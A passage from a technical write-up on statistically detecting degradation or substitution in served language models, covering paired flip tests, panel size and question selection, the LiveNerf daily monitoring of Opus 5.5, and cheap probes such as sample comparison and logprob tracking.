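The team's main experiments used models from the Llama and Mistral families and six sets of questions (five for the largest model, with about 20,000 questions). When the 8-billion-parameter Llama was rerun on the same or different servers, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers flipped, with no significant decline. The flip rate varied widely between question sets. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on competition mathematics, where 6.6% of the answers flipped.

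The team then tested versions that store or process numbers at lower precision. One used 8-bit numbers only for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, and for the cache of intermediate results that this step reads. This version is "8-bit attention" in the table. The p-values are from the test on all questions together.

| Model and change | b | c | Flip rate | Points lost | p-value |
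|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.03% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 485 | 362 | 4.18% | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | 453 | 395 | 4.18% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 24B, 8-bit floating point | 875 | 853 | 6.83% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
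| Mistral 24B, 4-bit weights | 1,454 | 1,235 | 10.64% | 0.87 | 0.00001 |

The second and third rows have almost the same flip rate. In the second, slightly more answers improved than got worse, while in the third, 54% of the flips were for the worse. Both versions differed from the original on far more answers than a rerun did, but only the third was measurably less accurate. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, proposes a test for any change in the outputs. Such a test could not show which of the two versions had become less accurate.

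Simple rules of thumb do badly on the same data. Kübler's team applied two from earlier work: flag any loss of more than 2 points, or flag any flip rate of 5% or more. The first rule misses every decline in the table. The second flags two versions with no significant decline and misses the 8-bit integer version of the 70-billion-parameter model, which had lost 0.61 points.

The smallest significant loss in the table is 0.29 points, in the fifth row. According to the paper's abstract, the tests can confidently attribute a loss of about this size to degradation, a claim that seems too strong. The p-value is 0.025, and the team made 17 such comparisons, so about one result below 0.05 would be expected even if every version were harmless. By the power formula below, the panel also has only about a 65% chance of detecting a true loss of that size. The result justifies a second run, but the case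 for a real decline is much stronger for the losses of 0.6 points or more.

Equal scores can also hide losses for particular users. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons, mostly between a compressed model and its original, and in 145 of them the two models had the same accuracy. In 128 of those 145, the two models got different questions right. Someone whose task is among the questions the new model newly gets wrong has a worse system, even if the model newly gets just as many others right.

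### Damage to one task or to all

A panel usually covers several tasks, and a fault may affect one or all of them. Kübler and colleagues combine the results in three ways, each suited to a different pattern of damage.

The pooled test adds up b and c, the flips in each direction, over all tasks as if they were one large set. It works best when a small loss affects most tasks, as happened with 8-bit attention in the smaller Llama. Flips from right to wrong outnumbered flips from wrong to right by 448 to 347 in mathematics, 479 to 393 in a broad knowledge test and 250 to 234 in reasoning puzzles. The three smaller sets showed no overall loss, and without the pooled figures it would have been hard to say whether the model was worse.

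The maximum-drop test uses only the task with the strongest evidence of decline, which is the one where b/(b + c) lies the most standard errors above one half. Among six tasks, one will often look bad by chance, so the p-value comes from simulating fair coin tosses for all six and counting how often the worst simulated task is at least as bad as the real one. This test can detect damage concentrated in one task that the pooled test misses. In a version of the small Llama with 8-bit weights, the totals were 577 flips for the worse and 549 for the better, giving a pooled p-value of 0.21. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the counts were 17 and 4, which give a p-value of 0.004 alone and 0.014 after correcting for choosing the worst of six tasks.

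Fisher's method adds the natural logarithms of the tasks' p-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with the distribution it would follow if nothing had changed. Weak signals can add up, so three tasks with p-values of 0.10 each, none significant alone, give a combined p-value of about 0.03. In the team's simulations, the pooled test was the most powerful when every task had declined slightly, and the maximum-drop test was the most powerful when only one had. Fisher's method came between them in both cases.

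The researchers report a decline when any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although the rate was lower in the simulations because the three tests tend to agree. A tester who wants to guarantee a rate of at most 5% can instead require a p-value below 0.017 from at least one test. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to group questions into tasks. The grouping affects the two results that aren't pooled, and someone who tries several groupings will eventually find one with a task that seems to have declined.

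### How many questions it takes

The same reasoning tells a tester how large a panel has to be. The estimated loss is (b − c)/N. If the system hasn't changed, this estimate has a standard error of √(p/N), where p is the flip probability. A one-sided test at the 5% threshold reports a decline when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that point 80% of the time, the true loss δ must lie another 0.842 standard errors higher, or about 2.49 in all. Solving δ = 2.49 × √(p/N) for N gives

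N ≈ 6.18 × p/δ².

With 10% flips and a loss of one point, p is 0.10 and δ is 0.01, so the panel needs about 6,200 questions. Without pairing, the sum of the two runs' variances replaces p. For a system with 50% accuracy, that sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so each run would need about 31,000 questions, five times as many. The loss is squared in the formula, so detecting a three-point loss takes only about 690 paired questions.

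| Flip rate | Loss of 0.3 points | Loss of 1 point | Loss of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34,000 | 3,100 | 340 |
| 10% | 69,000 | 6,200 | 690 |
| 20% | 137,000 | 12,400 | 1,400 |

These figures are for a one-sided test. A two-sided test needs the 2.8 standard errors used in the earlier examples and about 27% more questions. Solving the formula for effect size gives a minimum detectable effect of roughly 8 points for a panel of 100 questions with 10% flips. Such a panel can detect a serious fault but not a slow decline of a point or two.

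The flip rate in the formula should be the rate expected between the healthy system and a degraded one. The rerun control gives only a lower limit. The small Llama flipped on 1.3% of questions in a rerun, but on 12.6% with 4-bit weights. In Singh's collection the median was 12%, and half of the comparisons fell between 6% and 23%. The rate depends little on how hard the questions are. Compressed models disagreed with their originals on 14% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on only 5% in GPQA, a harder set of science questions, so GPQA needs about a third as many questions for the same precision. Questions that never flip use compute but add no evidence, so Kübler's team recommends leaving them out.

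Pairing saves fewer questions when the two systems are less alike. Singh's comparisons needed about a quarter as many questions as an unpaired test, while Kotawala found a median reduction by a factor of 2.15 for pairs of different models on a public leaderboard. The formula also assumes that questions flip independently. Ten questions about the same document may all go wrong together, in which case they provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions. When Kotawala accounted for subject groups in a test of 12,032 questions, the number of neighbouring pairs in the top ten that the test could not reliably separate rose from four to six out of nine.

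### Showing that a system has not got worse

A test that finds no significant decline may have used too few questions to detect one. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a system twice, and five answers get worse while five get better. The score is unchanged and the p-value is 0.62, but a system that had lost three points could easily produce the same result.

To show that the system is still good enough, the tester has to reverse the null hypothesis with a non-inferiority test. The null hypothesis is then that the system has lost at least a set margin, which is the largest loss the tester will accept. The tester rejects it at the 5% level if the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. In the example of ten flips, the standard error is √10/100, or 3.2 points, so the upper limit is 0 + 1.645 × 3.2 = 5.2 points. The tester can rule out a loss of six points but not three.

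The two tests answer different questions, and all four combinations of their results can occur. Using the losses and standard errors that Kübler and colleagues report, and a margin of one point:

| Comparison | Points lost | Upper limit | Significant decline? | Loss of 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | 0.29 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
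| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | 0.79 | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| 100 questions, 5 worse and 5 better | 0 | 5.2 | No | No |

The second row describes a system that is probably worse, though by less than the tester cares about. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, contains similar cases. Four models showed a significant difference between the two languages on 900 matched puzzles, but the differences were at most 4.8 points and the stated margin for equivalence was 10. The paper calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". With a margin of three points, which many users would prefer, a difference of 4.8 could not have passed as equivalent.

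The margin therefore has to come from what users can tolerate, and the tester has to set it before looking at the results. Otherwise the tester can always find a margin that the system meets. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. Singh does not call any of them false, but none came with a margin stated in advance or with the answers to the individual questions, which readers would need to run the test themselves.

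A non-inferiority test needs about as many questions as a test for decline. If the system has not changed, the formula above applies with the margin in place of the loss, so a margin of one point and 10% flips again require about 6,200 questions. If the system has lost half a point, only half a point separates it from the margin, and the number rises to about 25,000. Singh uses the same formula for a stricter test of equivalence, which must rule out both gains and losses larger than the margin. His numbers are too low for that test. They give a power of about 60%, and reaching the stated 80% takes nearly 40% more questions.

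A margin for the whole panel can also hide a loss on one task. The small Llama with 8-bit weights lost 0.11 points overall, with an upper limit of about 0.3, so it would comfortably pass with a one-point margin. On the graduate-level science questions alone, it lost 1.1 points, with an upper limit of 1.7. A tester whose users ask such questions should set a separate margin for that task and include enough questions to test it.

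If nobody can agree on a margin, the tester can report the upper limit on the loss. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study with more than 11,000 paired trials, does this for a different measure, reporting the tightest margin its data support instead of whether the result fell within a margin the researchers chose. For the panel of 100 questions, the tester would report that the score was unchanged and that the system might have lost up to 5 points. A customer who can tolerate a loss of 10 points could keep using the system on that evidence, but one who can tolerate only 2 would need a larger panel.

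## Choosing questions that can register a decline

Running thousands of questions every day is expensive, so testers want each question to provide as much evidence as possible. The best questions are those on which a fault changes the results a lot compared with their normal variation. Which questions are best depends on the kind of fault.

### Small shifts and ruined answers

Let p be a question's pass rate, the probability that the healthy system answers it correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect answer scores 0, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1 − p)). This noise is greatest for boundary items, which are questions the healthy system answers correctly only some of the time, and it is a possible drawback of using them.

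They are in fact the best choice for a fault that makes the system slightly worse at everything, as a mild loss of numerical precision might. Such a fault hardly matters on questions that are far too easy or far too hard for the system. A simple way to model this uses the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds. Suppose the fault lowers the log-odds of every question by the same small amount Δ. The slope of the pass rate against the log-odds is p(1 − p), so the pass rate falls by about p(1 − p)Δ. Dividing this drop by the noise gives

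√(p(1 − p)) × Δ.

This ratio is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5Δ, and falls to about 0.1Δ at p = 0.99. The number of answers needed to detect a change grows with the inverse square of the ratio, so a tester needs about 25 times as many answers from questions with a 99% pass rate as from those with a 50% pass rate.

Other faults ruin some of the correct answers regardless of difficulty. If a server cuts off one reply in twenty, an easy question suffers as often as a hard one. When the fault removes a fixed share f of the correct answers, the pass rate falls from p to p(1 − f), a drop of pf. The ratio of drop to noise is now

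f × √(p/(1 − p)),

which keeps growing as p approaches 1. It equals f at a pass rate of 50%, 3f at 90% and about 10f at 99%. If a system normally fails a question once in a thousand attempts, a single failure is already suspicious.

The two faults have very different effects on the same questions. Here Δ is 0.4 and f is 5%:

| Healthy pass rate | After the log-odds fall by 0.4 | After 5% of right answers are lost |
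|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 85.8% | 85.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.85% | 94.9% |

Suppose a tester can ask 100 questions and knows exactly how often a healthy system passes each one. If all 100 are boundary questions, which a healthy system passes 50% of the time, the tester reports a decline when the system gets 41 or fewer right. If all 100 are near-certain questions, which a healthy system passes 99.9% of the time, the tester reports a decline when the system fails two or more. With 50 of each, the tester reports a decline when the system gets 18 or fewer boundary questions right or fails two or more near-certain ones.

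| Panel | False alarms | Detects the 0.4 shift | Detects the 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 boundary items | 4.4% | 61% | 11% |
| 100 near-certain questions | 0.5% | 1% | 97% |
| 50 of each | 3.4% | 33% | 75% |

Each specialised panel is nearly useless for detecting the fault that the other panel targets. The mixed panel is less sensitive to each fault than the better specialised panel, but it has a reasonable chance of catching either one over a few repeats. The tester has to score the two groups of items separately. If the scores are combined, noise from the boundary items hides the few extra failures, and the chance of detecting the 5% loss drops from 75% to about 25% at the same false-alarm rate.

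### Two damaged Llama models

The experiments by Kübler and colleagues include damage of both kinds. One is the smaller Llama model with 8-bit attention, a mild loss of precision. The other is the 4-bit version of the larger Llama, whose score collapsed, apparently because of a bug in the serving software. Their counts of individual answers show how different the damage was:

| Altered system | Right before | Of these, lost | Wrong before | Of these, gained |
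|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | 10,728 | 1,241 (12%) | 14,554 | 1,042 (7%) |
| Llama 70B, 4-bit weights with the apparent bug | 11,592 | 9,383 (81%) | 8,690 | 1,380 (16%) |

With the mild loss of precision, the system gained almost as many right answers as it lost. With the serving fault, it lost most of its right answers, so the fault should be easiest to see on questions that the healthy system nearly always got right.

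Two of the question sets support this. The healthy 70-billion-parameter model scored 89.1% on IFEval, 541 instructions that a program can check, and 31.4% on GPQA, the set of 1,192 graduate-level science questions. The fault made the model fail 87% of the IFEval items and 75% of the GPQA questions it had previously got right, but its score fell by 76 points on IFEval and only 5 on GPQA. The GPQA score fell less because there were few correct answers to lose and the damaged model correctly answered 27% of the questions it had previously missed, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. The fall was 20 standard errors on IFEval and 2.6 on GPQA, although GPQA had more than twice as many questions.

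Questions that a working system almost always answers correctly are better than hard ones for detecting a near-total breakdown, and the tester needs very few of them. A tester who picked GPQA for its difficulty would have had only modest evidence that an almost completely broken system had declined.

If an agent's calculator or search tool stops working, most questions that need it will fail and the rest will be unaffected. Even a large panel will miss the fault if none of its questions need the tool. Suppose the tester includes three questions that do, each with a 99% pass rate when the system is healthy. If failures are independent, the chance that a healthy system fails all three is one in a million. Covering five tools this way would take only 15 questions. But failures may not be independent, since a brief network problem could make all three questions fail together, so the tester should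 repeat them a little later before treating the failure as lasting.

These data can't show whether the mild loss of precision was easiest to see on boundary items, because an overall score doesn't give the pass rate of each question. The tester has to ask each question several times to find the boundary items.

### Removing the questions that never flip

Kübler's team ran the healthy 8-billion-parameter Llama ten times on all 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU. They chose a temperature of 0.3 so that about 20% of the answers would flip each time. On 5,604 questions, the model was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and the team proposed removing these questions from later tests.

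The McNemar test uses only the questions that flip, but nobody knows which those will be until the repeat is over, so the team used the ten noisy runs to predict them. They then checked the prediction on two real alterations, 8-bit attention and 4-bit weights:

| | 8-bit attention | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flips on all 12,032 questions | 1,864 | 2,472 |
| Flips on the questions kept | 1,662 (89%) | 2,116 (86%) |
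| Flips on the questions removed | 202 (11%) | 356 (14%) |

The shorter set is almost half the size of the original but keeps most of the flips. Taking 5,604 from 12,032 leaves 6,428 questions, but the paper reports 6,807 and bases its percentages on that number. With 6,428, the flip rates on the shorter set are 26% and 33% instead of the published 24% and 31%. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because the set shrank by either 47% or 43%, depending on which count is right.

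The flips were heavily concentrated. With 8-bit attention, about 26% of the kept questions flipped, compared with fewer than 4% of those removed. This is good evidence that a mild loss of precision changes answers mainly on boundary items. (The same idea works for single tokens, using prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied.)

This is weaker evidence that the shorter set detects degradation just as well. Judging that requires knowing how many of the flips were for the worse, which the paper doesn't report for the shorter set. Some of the removed flips could be especially valuable, because if the healthy model was right all ten times and the altered one is wrong, damage is a more likely explanation than it would be for a boundary item. In the team's main experiment, which used a non-generative version of MMLU-Pro, 8-bit attention caused a net loss of 86 right answers. The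 shortened generative test left out 202 flips, which might have contained much of the evidence of a decline or none of it, depending on their direction.

Ten runs are also too few to reliably separate questions whose results vary from those whose results don't. A question with a 95% pass rate has a 60% chance of being answered correctly all ten times, so the discarded group probably contains many questions the system would sometimes get wrong. The group also mixes always-right questions with always-wrong ones, so removing all of it loses the near-certain questions that would reveal a broken system. For a general-purpose panel, it makes more sense to remove the always-wrong questions and most of the always-right ones, and to keep a few dozen always-right questions as a separate group.

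Screening requires ten runs on the full set, or about 120,000 answers. Each later run needs about 5,600 fewer answers, so screening saves answers overall only after roughly 21 runs, or about three weeks of daily testing. A tester who plans only one check after an update would do better to run the full set.

### LiveNerf's 78 questions

LiveNerf, an open-source project by an independent developer, has publicly tried a panel of boundary items on a commercial model. NinjaHawk (2026) describes its first month in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. The project began on 24 September 2026, about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, to find out whether the model would get worse, as users often claim new models do.

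NinjaHawk started with 2,336 questions from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics and the AIME competitions of 2025 and 2026, and asked Opus 5.5 each one four times. The model answered about 93% correctly on the first attempt. On roughly 97% of the questions, it was either right all four times or wrong all four times. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions whose results varied and froze them as the panel. Every day, LiveNerf runs the panel and 12 control questions through a fixed version of Claude Code, with fixed prompts and grading.

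The small share of usable questions is typical when a strong model is tested on an old benchmark. Four attempts per question is also a rough screen. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 66% chance of getting it right on all four attempts, so NinjaHawk probably missed many questions that the model would sometimes get wrong.

Choosing questions this way makes the screening results unsuitable as a baseline. Suppose 1,000 questions all have a true pass rate of 95% and the tester keeps only those with at least one failure in four attempts. About 185 qualify, and their average score during screening is 73%. On the next run they return to about 95%, an apparent gain of 22 points without any change in the system. LiveNerf avoided this trap by using its first ten days of regular runs as the baseline and comparing later ten-day windows with them:

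| Window | Median output tokens | Accuracy | Reported change in accuracy (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 (baseline) | 588 | 58.4% | – |
| Days 11–20 | 606 | 59.2% | up 0.7 points (1.8) |
| Days 21–30 | 594 | 57.1% | down 1.5 points (1.8) |

(The reported changes differ slightly from the differences between the rounded averages.) Neither window met NinjaHawk's preregistered threshold for declaring a change. The minimum detectable effect was about 6.6 points per window, compared with about 5 points using the earlier figure of 2.8 standard errors. One likely reason for the difference is that the project uses a 99% confidence threshold, which gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

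NinjaHawk concludes that LiveNerf has found no sustained change in accuracy on this panel, which is as far as the data go. By the method for non-inferiority in the previous section, the last window rules out a loss of more than about 4.5 points at the 5% level. But 4.5 points on a panel of boundary items can mean very different things for users:

- If the fault affected only the 78 boundary items and left the other questions alone, the loss would be about 0.15 points on the original 2,336.
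- If the fault ruined the same share of right answers everywhere, a fall of 4.5 points from 58.4% would mean that about 8% of right answers were lost. On the original questions, the score would fall from 93% to about 86%.

LiveNerf is therefore very sensitive to slight weakening but quite insensitive to occasional outright failure. A fault that causes such failures would have to ruin about 11% of correct answers to reach the minimum detectable effect. If the test included 100 questions that the model almost always answers correctly, a fault of that size would cause about 11 failures among them on the first day. Adding these questions would be cheap and would make the result much more informative.

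The project also covers only one model, and its questions don't test coding agents or long conversations. Fixing the version of Claude Code prevents changes in the tester's software from affecting the results, but the panel would then miss a bug that reached users in a newer version. The raw logs are public, though, the thresholds were fixed in advance, and none of the first 34 scheduled days is missing. NinjaHawk has extended the series from 30 to 45 days, and the third comparison window was still incomplete when the report came out on 27 October.

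### Lower effort, fewer tokens

A result of "no change" is more convincing if the panel has already registered a known decline. A positive control provides that check. The tester deliberately degrades the system, runs the panel and sees whether the planned test reports a change. NinjaHawk did this by lowering the model's reasoning effort from high to medium and then to low:

| Effort compared with high | Change in accuracy | Change in output tokens |
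|---|---|---|
| Medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |

If the ± figures are standard errors, as they are for the ten-day windows, neither fall in accuracy reaches the project's 99% threshold, so the control did not show that the accuracy test works. It gave a rough idea of what the daily runs, which contain more data, could detect. A true fall of 8.3 points would be more than four standard errors in a ten-day window, so LiveNerf would almost certainly detect it. A fall of 4.2 points would be a little over two, and LiveNerf would probably miss it in any one window. Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default effort in March 2026 was the same step, from high to medium.

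The positive control would have needed about ten times as many runs to confirm a true loss of 4.2 points with 80% power at the 99% threshold. A control should have at least as much data as the comparison it is meant to validate. Otherwise, a negative result could mean either that the panel is insensitive or that the control had too few runs.

The number of output tokens changed much more clearly. The median stayed within about 3% of its baseline across the three daily windows, so a 26% fall would stand out. Token counts have an advantage because each answer gives a number on a long scale, whereas the accuracy score records only right or wrong. Suppose the length of repeated answers to the same question varies with a standard deviation of 30%. Averaged over 78 questions, the difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 4.8%, so a 26% fall is more than five standard errors.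 For accuracy, the 1.8-point standard error of the ten-day comparison implies about 5.7 points for a comparison of two single days, so the 4.2-point loss from medium effort would be less than one standard error.

Token counts are easy to record, so every panel should include them. They can show that a model's behavior has changed, but they don't measure quality. A model can become more concise without getting worse, or write twice as much because it repeats itself. A broken tool might lead to longer answers if the model tries to work around it, or shorter ones if it gives up. If the count changes but accuracy doesn't, it makes sense to run more questions and find out why.

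NinjaHawk's other positive control shows why the token count alone can't identify a cause. When the older model Opus 5 replaced Opus 5.5, token use fell by about 23%, almost the same reduction as medium effort produced. Accuracy changed by −3.8 ± 6.3 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two models. NinjaHawk rightly concludes that a test that can't detect a particular substitution can't support a claim that the substitution hasn't happened.

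The panel's answers might still be enough to detect a swap, because two models with similar averages usually fail on different questions. Suppose switching to the older model raises the pass rate from 30% to 70% on 20 questions and lowers it from 70% to 30% on another 20. The average stays the same, but over ten daily runs each of these questions goes from about three right answers to about seven, or the reverse. A test that adds up the squared changes for each question would detect this easily, though it wouldn't show which model was better.

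A single positive control covers only one kind of fault, but a customer can usually run several by lowering the reasoning effort, calling an older model, disabling a tool or setting a short limit on reply length. Each should affect a different part of the panel. A customer can't lower the precision of a closed model's weights, but can try the panel on an open-weight model and its compressed version. This is an imperfect substitute, because a boundary item for the closed model may be too hard for a smaller open one.

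### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

NinjaHawk reviewed the 78 questions in the panel and two that were later excluded. Of these 80, eight had answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 were ambiguous, so nearly half had some problem.

The screening is partly responsible for the flawed questions in the panel. A strong model nearly always correctly answers clear questions that are well within its ability, so the screening removes them. If two answers are defensible, the model may sometimes give one and sometimes the other, which makes the question look like an ideal boundary item. A small share of flawed questions in the original pool can therefore become a large share of the panel. For example, if 100 of the 2,336 questions were flawed, and 20 of those and 60 of the 2,236 sound ones gave mixed results, flawed questions would rise from 4% of the pool to 25% of the panel.

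A wrong answer key can make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, but the key lists B. The healthy system answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, so it scores 30%. A fault then makes it less reliable, so it gives each answer half the time, and its score rises to 50%.

Wrong answer keys dilute a panel's signal. If eight of LiveNerf's 78 questions had wrong keys and a fault lowered the true pass rate of every question by 10 points, the measured pass rate would fall by 10 points on the 70 sound questions and could rise by as much on the other eight. The panel's overall pass rate would then fall by only about 8 points, and the tester would need nearly 60% more questions to make up for losing a fifth of the signal. The loss is smaller if the system's mistakes are spread over several wrong options, because fewer of them match the key.

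Ambiguous questions are probably the more serious problem for a repeat test. If 30 questions each have two defensible answers, and a harmless update makes the model switch from the expected answer to the other one on ten of them, the score falls by ten questions. The lower score will recur every day, so more repeats only make the false evidence of degradation look stronger.

Errors that affect every run equally do much less harm to a repeat test than to a ranking. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 answer keys are wrong, and two systems both answer the 90 sound questions correctly. One system also answers the other ten correctly, but scores only 90. The other saw the benchmark during training and reproduces its wrong keys, so it scores 100 and ranks first despite being less accurate. A repeat test compares each system with its own baseline, so the ten bad questions use up queries but don't affect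 the difference as long as the system keeps answering them the same way. A panel of boundary items lacks this protection because it consists of questions whose answers vary between runs.

The best time to check the answer keys is after screening and before the baseline, when the tester has a manageable 80 questions to read instead of 2,336. LiveNerf found problems with its keys after data collection had begun. NinjaHawk left the panel unchanged, published the list of doubtful questions and provided an analysis for checking their effect. That was better than quietly deleting the questions, since a tester who removes questions after seeing the scores can produce a decline or make one disappear. But the main result still depends partly on questions without a clear right answer.

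### Subsets that estimate a score

Researchers also shorten benchmarks to estimate a model's score on the full set without running all of it. Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks are two early methods. Such methods can start from many models' results on the full benchmark and group the questions that the same models tend to get right. The evaluator then asks one question from each group and weights it by the group's size.

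Some of them rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. In a common version, the probability that a system answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where θ is the system's ability, d is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker systems from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The evaluator estimates a and d from many models' results, then estimates a new model's θ from a short test and uses it to predict the answers to the questions that were not asked.

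If a fault lowers θ by a small amount, the log-odds of a correct answer to each question fall by a times that amount. This is the small-shift model from the start of the section, except that some questions now respond more strongly than others. One answer provides a²p(1 − p) of information about θ, so boundary items are also the better choice under this theory, especially those with high discrimination. A tester who has such estimates can use them to choose questions for the part of the panel meant to detect slight weakening.

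A subset that estimates the full score well can still be poor at detecting drift, because it has to represent the whole benchmark, including the many questions that the monitored system always gets right or always gets wrong. If a subset of the 2,336 questions accurately predicted the 93% score, it would consist mostly of questions that Opus 5.5 never misses. The 58.4% score on LiveNerf's panel is useless as an estimate of the full score, but accuracy on nearly all of the panel's questions can rise or fall.

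The weights can also add noise. If one question represents a group that makes up 15% of the benchmark, a single chance flip on it changes the estimated score by 15 percentage points. That may be acceptable when most models answer the question consistently, but it's a serious problem if the one model the tester runs every day sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong.

The theory also assumes that one ability, or a small number of abilities, explains which questions a system gets right. The estimates come from working models, and a broken system may fail in a way that no working model does. In the version where all questions have the same discrimination, the estimate of θ depends only on how many questions the system gets right, not on which ones. Suppose a healthy system normally gets all of ten easy questions right and five of ten hard ones. If it fails two easy questions and happens to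 get seven hard ones right, its total is still 15 and its estimated ability is the same. But if a healthy system has a 99% pass rate on each easy question, it would fail two or more of the ten in only about 0.4% of runs, so this pattern is strong evidence of a fault that the ability estimate does not reflect.

For a repeat test, a subset's accuracy in estimating the full score also matters less than how much the estimate varies when the system stays the same and how much it moves when the system breaks. If a subset always overestimates a system's score by 2 points, the error appears in both the baseline and the repeat and cancels out. A tester can measure the variation with a rerun control and the movement with a few positive controls, so there is no reason to choose a subset on its published accuracy alone.

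However the tester chooses boundary items, they can become less sensitive when the system is updated. If an update raises the log-odds of every question by 3, a question with a 50% pass rate moves to about 95%, and the tester needs more than five times as many answers to detect the same small shift in log-odds. The tester therefore has to screen the panel again when setting a new baseline, preferably from a large reserve of questions already checked for incorrect answer keys. The near-certain questions can usually stay, since an update that improves the system won't make them less certain.

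## One-token probes that register any change

Even a well-chosen panel needs many answers, and someone has to check its answer key. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, a public project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days because of the expense. A tester who only wants to know whether the system has changed can use much cheaper tests. In the cheapest, the input is a single letter and the reply is a single token.

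One token can be enough to reveal a change because a model uses a large part of its weights to compute it. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) usually adjusts all the weights a little, and quantization rounds most of them. Either change slightly shifts the probability of every next token, even after an input that has nothing to do with the change. In *Model Equality Testing*, for example, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, their test could tell its continuations from the original model's more than half the time.

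### Comparing samples of longer answers

That test works on whole answers. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference system and to the API, and collects several answers to each prompt at temperature 1. The reference can be a copy of the model on the tester's own machine or the same API at an earlier date. To compare two answers to one prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the two systems are identical, an answer from one should match an answer from the other as closely as two answers from the same system match each other. The distance between the systems is

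matches within the reference sample + matches within the API sample − 2 × matches between the samples,

where each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two API answers also agree at 12, and one of each agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical systems it would be close to zero. Statisticians call this kind of distance the maximum mean discrepancy. The p-value comes from shuffling the answers between the two samples many times, or from drawing many pairs of samples from the reference.

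Counting matches position by position misses some differences. If one system answers "red car" or "blue van" equally often and the other answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often, the measured distance between them is zero. Comparing whole answers would catch this, but two long answers are almost never identical, so this would require far more answers.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models, using 25 Wikipedia prompts and ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They compared each model with three lower-precision versions and one with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its word choices. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

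In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one provider. Meta had published the weights for all of these models, and 11 endpoints differed from those weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another developer's model.

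Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), got much worse results with the same method. Its power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would achieve by chance. Both teams used 50-token answers at temperature 1, so those settings don't explain the disagreement. A tester should run a positive control on the model in question before relying on the 77% figure.

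Cai's team also found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, and concluded that the test can't be fully trusted. This is a serious objection for an auditor checking whether a provider runs the promised weights. It matters less for a repeat test that compares an API's answers with its own earlier ones, because any quirks in the provider's software affect both samples. If the distance between those samples grows, something in the system has changed, though it may be the software rather than the weights.

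### The logprobs after the letter x

Detecting a small shift in probability from a model's answers alone takes many requests. Suppose a change lowers a token's probability from 90% to 89.5%. A tester who sees only which token came out needs about 58,000 replies before the change and as many after it to detect the difference with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Some APIs also return logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities. In this example, the logprob falls by about 0.0056. If it varies between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.005, about 13 requests before the change and 13 after it are enough.

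Logprobs do fluctuate, because of the rounding effects that make greedy answers vary, so the tester can't simply check whether two lists of them are equal. Chauvin and colleagues treat each list as a random draw and compare averages. Their method, logprob tracking, has five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the logprobs of the most probable tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of these.
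2. Repeat the request, for example ten times for the baseline and ten times later.
3. Average each token's logprob over the ten baseline replies and over the ten later ones. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens.
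5. Get the p-value from a permutation test that shuffles the 20 replies into two new groups of ten.

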